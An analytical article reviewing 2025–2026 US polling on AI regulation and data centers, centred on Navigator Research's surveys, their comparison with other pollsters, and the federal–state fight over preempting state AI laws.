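Annenberg's question is among the closest to Navigator's. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, a wording that offers a clear middle answer and doesn't mention harm. In June and July 2026, 68% answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". In Navigator's October poll, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Annenberg recruits its respondents by random sampling, so the similar results are good evidence that Navigator's majority didn't come from its use of an opt-in panel.

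In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports offered likely voters a more ideological choice, asking whether the government needs to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. It found that 64% chose regulation and 26% chose the free market. Someone satisfied with existing rules could choose regulation here without wanting more of it, so the similar percentages don't measure quite the same opinion. But a majority still chose regulation when the alternative was a principle many conservatives hold.

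The Fox News results are less comparable, although they look stronger. In May, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but voters who wanted it to remove rules could also have given that answer. When asked which should come first in regulation, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. That question presupposes regulation and measures what voters want it to do.

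Other pollsters provide only weak evidence that support rose during 2026. Annenberg's "too little" share went from 65% in February and March to 68% in the summer, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of two points to a rise of seven. Most respondents took part in both surveys, but even comparing the same people's answers doesn't rule out zero change. Rasmussen Reports' *Regulate Artificial Intelligence, Most Voters Say* reported 61% in March, and Rasmussen's figure later rose by three points, which is also within sampling error. Both changes are in the same direction as Navigator's, so a small rise is plausible.

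The polls agree more clearly that Democrats favor regulation more than Republicans do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answered "too little". The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on the same day as Navigator's October survey, found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation, according to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Navigator's Republican figure was also 61%. The gap between the parties may partly reflect Democrats' opinion of the current government, especially in Annenberg's survey, where respondents judged the government's record. But most Republicans also wanted stricter rules, even though a Republican president was resisting them.

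## The arguments Navigator tested and their place in debates over AI law

Navigator asked people about their general preference on regulation and tested messages on narrower disputes, such as whether to build more data centers and who should pay for their electricity. These arguments became important in the 2026 elections, but they were mostly separate from the main legal dispute over AI, which was whether the federal government should stop states from regulating it.

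### The December 2025 data center test

In its December 2025 survey, Navigator tested the argument that building more data centers would boost the economy, create good-paying local jobs and keep the country competitive with China. It set this against two replies. In the first, building would continue, but with protections for consumers and the environment, and tech companies would have to "pay their fair share." The second called for slowing or stopping construction on the grounds that data centers drain local energy, raise costs, damage the economy and people's health, and enrich tech billionaires.

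Russell and colleagues reported that the consumer-protection reply beat the case for building by a net 44 points, while the slow-or-stop reply beat it by a net four. If every respondent chose a side, as in Navigator's test of arguments about spending cuts, the consumer-protection reply won 72% to 28% and the slow-or-stop reply won 52% to 48%. The 20-point difference in support between the two replies is more than three times the margin of error, even if only half the sample saw each one.

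The consumer-protection reply may have won partly because it allowed for building data centers, so voters who wanted the jobs and tax revenue could choose it without giving up either. Voters opposed to any data centers would probably have chosen it too, since the only alternative was to encourage more of them. The reply also came with no stated drawback, such as the risk that strict conditions would send a project to another state.

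The replies differed in tone as well as policy. The slow-or-stop reply called construction "rampant" and attacked billionaires, which may have sounded excessive to people who had barely heard of the issue. The test can't separate dislike of the policy from dislike of the wording.

About half of voters preferred the argument for slowing or stopping data center construction to one that offered jobs and an advantage over China. Yet only 32% of voters in the same survey opposed a data center in their own community, while 36% supported one and 32% were unsure. Many voters without a firm view were apparently open to the case against building.

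### Did the advice still hold in 2026?

By September 2026, many of those undecided voters seem to have made up their minds. Boudreau reported these changes:

| Answer | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose a data center in their community | 32% | 58% |
| Strongly oppose one | 17% | 36% |
| Data centers are bad for the country | 18% | 41% |
| Data centers are bad for the communities they are in | 25% | 44% |

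Each change is several times the margin of error. In September, 63% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 53% of Republicans opposed a local data center. Republicans had supported one by a net 15 points in December, so their net support had fallen by at least 21 points. That July, *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) covered another poll, which also found that opposition had risen across the political spectrum since January.

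Few voters seem to have formed their views of data centers by living near one. *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (Boudreau, 2026) described a February survey of 62 contested districts. Only 8% of respondents said they lived close to a data center, and 47% didn't know where the ones in their area were. But 84% said their utility costs had risen over the past year. 37% blamed utility companies, and 33% blamed industries that use a lot of energy, such as data centers, AI and cryptocurrency. In the September national survey, higher energy use and utility costs were the most common concern about data centers, at 44%, followed by water use at 38%.

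How pollsters describe a data center may also affect the answers. In May, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) described data centers as facilities that power high-speed internet for uses such as remote work, telehealth and streaming. Given that description, which didn't mention AI or electricity bills, 49% favored a new data center in their community and 40% opposed it. Opinion may have worsened between May and September, but the friendly description probably explains some of the difference from Navigator's result.

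Most voters in Navigator's September survey wanted data center construction to slow down or stop, which is close to the position that had performed much worse in December. Navigator's earlier advice may therefore be out of date, although voters who want slower construction may still prefer a message about protecting consumers to one about stopping data centers altogether. Repeating the December test would be the best way to find out.

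Other polls suggest that conditions on data center construction remained popular. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, reported in *On Data Centers, Voters Prefer Guardrails and Transparency Over Moratoriums* (2026) that voters favored safeguards over construction bans. In October, Chalfant's *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (2026) described a survey in which support for statewide moratoriums weakened if AI companies committed to paying related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage.

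Demanding that companies pay was probably still good advice in late 2026. Opening with "as we build more data centers" is harder to defend, because most voters opposed having one nearby. Clean energy may be another way to win some of them over. Global Strategy Group's June memo for the environmental campaign group Climate Power, *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), described opinion as "deeply fluid" and voters as receptive to data centers powered by wind and solar. That finding suited the client's interests, and the memo was not a Navigator report.

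Supporters and critics of data center construction also no longer clearly differed over whether companies should pay. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), the pro-development group Build American AI praised Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, for making companies pay for what they consume. Abbott had required them to cover their own infrastructure costs and paused new grid approvals pending an audit.

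His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, therefore needed a different attack. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, she accused him of backpedaling and called his new position an "election time political ploy." The December test had matched the consumer-protection reply against an opponent who offered no such conditions, so it provides little evidence of how the reply would do against a candidate who had already adopted it.

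### The July 2026 battleground test

Navigator tested harsher arguments about technology companies in summer 2026. For the survey, Impact Research interviewed 1,500 likely voters in 67 contested congressional districts from June 23 to July 1 (Navigator Research, *High Costs Raise Worries in the Battleground*, 2026). The results aren't directly comparable with those of the national polls.

Boudreau reported that 65% agreed with a statement that the chief executives of Big Tech, social media and AI companies were "part of a corrupt elite" who profited from harmful, addictive products and used the money to manipulate politics. Only 22% preferred a description of them as successful entrepreneurs who had built popular products and created jobs.

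This is strong evidence that the voters surveyed were hostile to technology executives in general, but weaker evidence about AI executives. Someone angry about social media could agree with the statement without having thought about AI. In its August summary of the result, Navigator Research mentioned AI executives but left out the other two groups.

In Navigator Research's October national survey, 65% of voters were unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Voters who had an opinion of them were more often negative. Altman was rated favorably by 13% and unfavorably by 22%, and Amodei by 6% and 12%. A campaign that focused on either man could draw on the existing opinions of only a minority of voters.

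The July survey also tested criticisms of technology companies. At least 60% of respondents found each one "very concerning," and those about harm to children and rising costs worried them most. The highest-ranked criticisms included ones about AI chatbots, scams on social media and the use of AI to deny patients' claims, while one about job losses from AI ranked last.

If at least 60% found every message very concerning, a majority was very worried about jobs, even though that message ranked lowest. Harm to a child or a refused medical claim may be easier to picture than a forecast of unemployment. Likely midterm voters also tend to be older, and those who are retired don't risk losing their own jobs.

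An argument that data centers had not delivered promised jobs did well. When given two statements, 62% agreed that data centers mostly run on their own and are not major job creators, while 22% chose a more positive statement. The critical statement cited an estimate that Virginia's data centers had created one permanent job for every $54 million invested. That estimate excludes temporary construction work and does not account for tax revenue, which had been among the most appealing benefits in December. Still, the result suggests that the jobs argument for building data centers, which the consumer-protection reply had left unchallenged, was vulnerable.

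### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. On December 11, three days after Navigator finished its first survey on AI and data centers, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also called for a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety and data center infrastructure. Those exceptions covered much of what worried voters most in Navigator's tests.

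The order did not stop the states, which were increasingly passing AI laws six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California and New York had enacted disclosure rules for developers of the most powerful models in 2025. Illinois went further and required independent safety audits, according to the law firm Mintz's August briefing, *AI Washington Report* (2026). Colorado passed a law to protect minors who use chatbots.

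In Congress, the new attempt at preemption (federal action that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws) was narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill on June 4, 2026, with a three-year limit on state action. The limit would have applied to state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

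The draft also required audits of leading AI companies twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it still met resistance from House Democrats within hours, and from unions and consumer groups. Mintz described the effort as stalled in August because of opposition to preemption. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly. In late October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law and described a court fight over Colorado's rules.

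Supporters of preemption make a serious argument that differing state laws burden companies, which usually want to release the same model throughout the country. A company may have to satisfy disclosure rules in California and New York, audits in Illinois and separate chatbot rules in Colorado. Mintz called this a "fragmented state-by-state compliance landscape." Large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than small ones can. The strictest state may also set the rules for everyone in practice. If compliance slows American developers, it could help their Chinese competitors.

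These arguments support a federal standard better than they support just blocking state laws. Until Congress passes a standard, blocking state laws would leave some risks without specific rules. The 2026 draft tried to answer this objection by combining preemption with duties for developers, but critics thought those duties were too weak or didn't justify preemption.

### What the polls measured about preemption

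In Navigator's published AI reports from this period, one item from the July battleground survey comes closest to the subject. Respondents read that Trump and congressional Republicans had taken millions from technology companies and then supported efforts to remove "AI and other laws" that protect people online. Fifty-four percent said this raised concerns, including 43% who called them very serious.

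The statement combined campaign money, Trump, his party and the removal of protections, and it didn't mention states, so responses to it don't measure opposition to preemption. Someone could be concerned about the money and still prefer one national rule.

In the same survey, 86% of respondents, including more than three-quarters of each party, said it was important for the next Congress to strengthen safety standards for technology companies. The lower figure for the statement about Trump and Republicans may partly reflect Republicans' reluctance to criticize their own side. Neither result shows whether voters would accept a federal law that canceled stronger rules in their own state.

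Some advocacy groups asked more direct poll questions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, promoted its own poll as showing "Broad Opposition to 10-Year State AI Ban." It also urged people to contact their governors about Trump's executive order, which it said would prevent states from passing laws to protect children from AI.

The poll is more relevant to the 2025 moratorium than anything Navigator published, but it is less useful for judging the 2026 draft, because a ten-year ban with no federal replacement is much easier to oppose than a three-year limit with audits and disclosure. Common Sense Media's warning about children's laws also omits that the order exempted child safety from its proposed federal law, though the order did not give such laws the same explicit protection from federal lawsuits.

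The patchwork argument should be tested separately, but Navigator doesn't seem to have done so. It tested competition with China only as one part of the case for building data centers. Assuming all respondents chose a side, 28% to 48% preferred that case, depending on the opposing argument. A fair test of preemption would compare a single national standard with the right of states to set stricter rules, and tell respondents what the national standard required.

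### Who used the findings

The clearest documented use of Navigator's technology polling is of its February 2025 survey about executives in the Trump administration, not of a message about AI law. The Tech Oversight Project publicized the results on February 11 in *Majorities Concerned About Big Tech Influence and Corruption* (2025). The group's executive director, Sacha Haworth, said voters were asking elected officials to "make it stop."

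The group listed results showing disapproval of the executives' influence, but none about what officials should do. Haworth also criticized Apple and Google, whereas the question about influence named Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos. The group was using the poll to support a broader campaign against technology monopolies.

The Tech Oversight Project cited a different pollster in a later fight over data center tax breaks in Virginia. Its newsletter *Survivor Parents to Tell Congress to Choose* reported a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Clean Virginia in which 67% of the state's voters supported ending the tax breaks. A state poll was more useful than a national one for a debate in the Virginia legislature.

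There is too little public evidence to credit Navigator with changing a vote on AI law or a candidate's position. Navigator's email sign-up form has an option for "Hill Staff" and asks for their office or committee, but inviting congressional staff to subscribe doesn't show that a legislator used a particular finding. A campaign could also follow Navigator's advice without ever mentioning it.

Similar wording is weak evidence because the same arguments were available elsewhere. According to *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025), data centers helped Democrats win elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in November 2025, a month before Navigator's test. By August 2026, candidates in at least 45 states had mentioned AI on their campaign websites, and data centers were by far the largest part of the AI policies they discussed, according to a Washington Post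 analysis cited by PBS.

The "corrupt elite" message also resembled arguments made elsewhere. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) said voters saw AI as a new tool in a system "already rigged for the elite." A Democrat who attacked AI executives in those terms could have taken the idea from Navigator, Blue Rose or years of campaigning against the wealthy. A memo or an adviser's account that named the poll would be much better evidence of Navigator's influence than similar wording.
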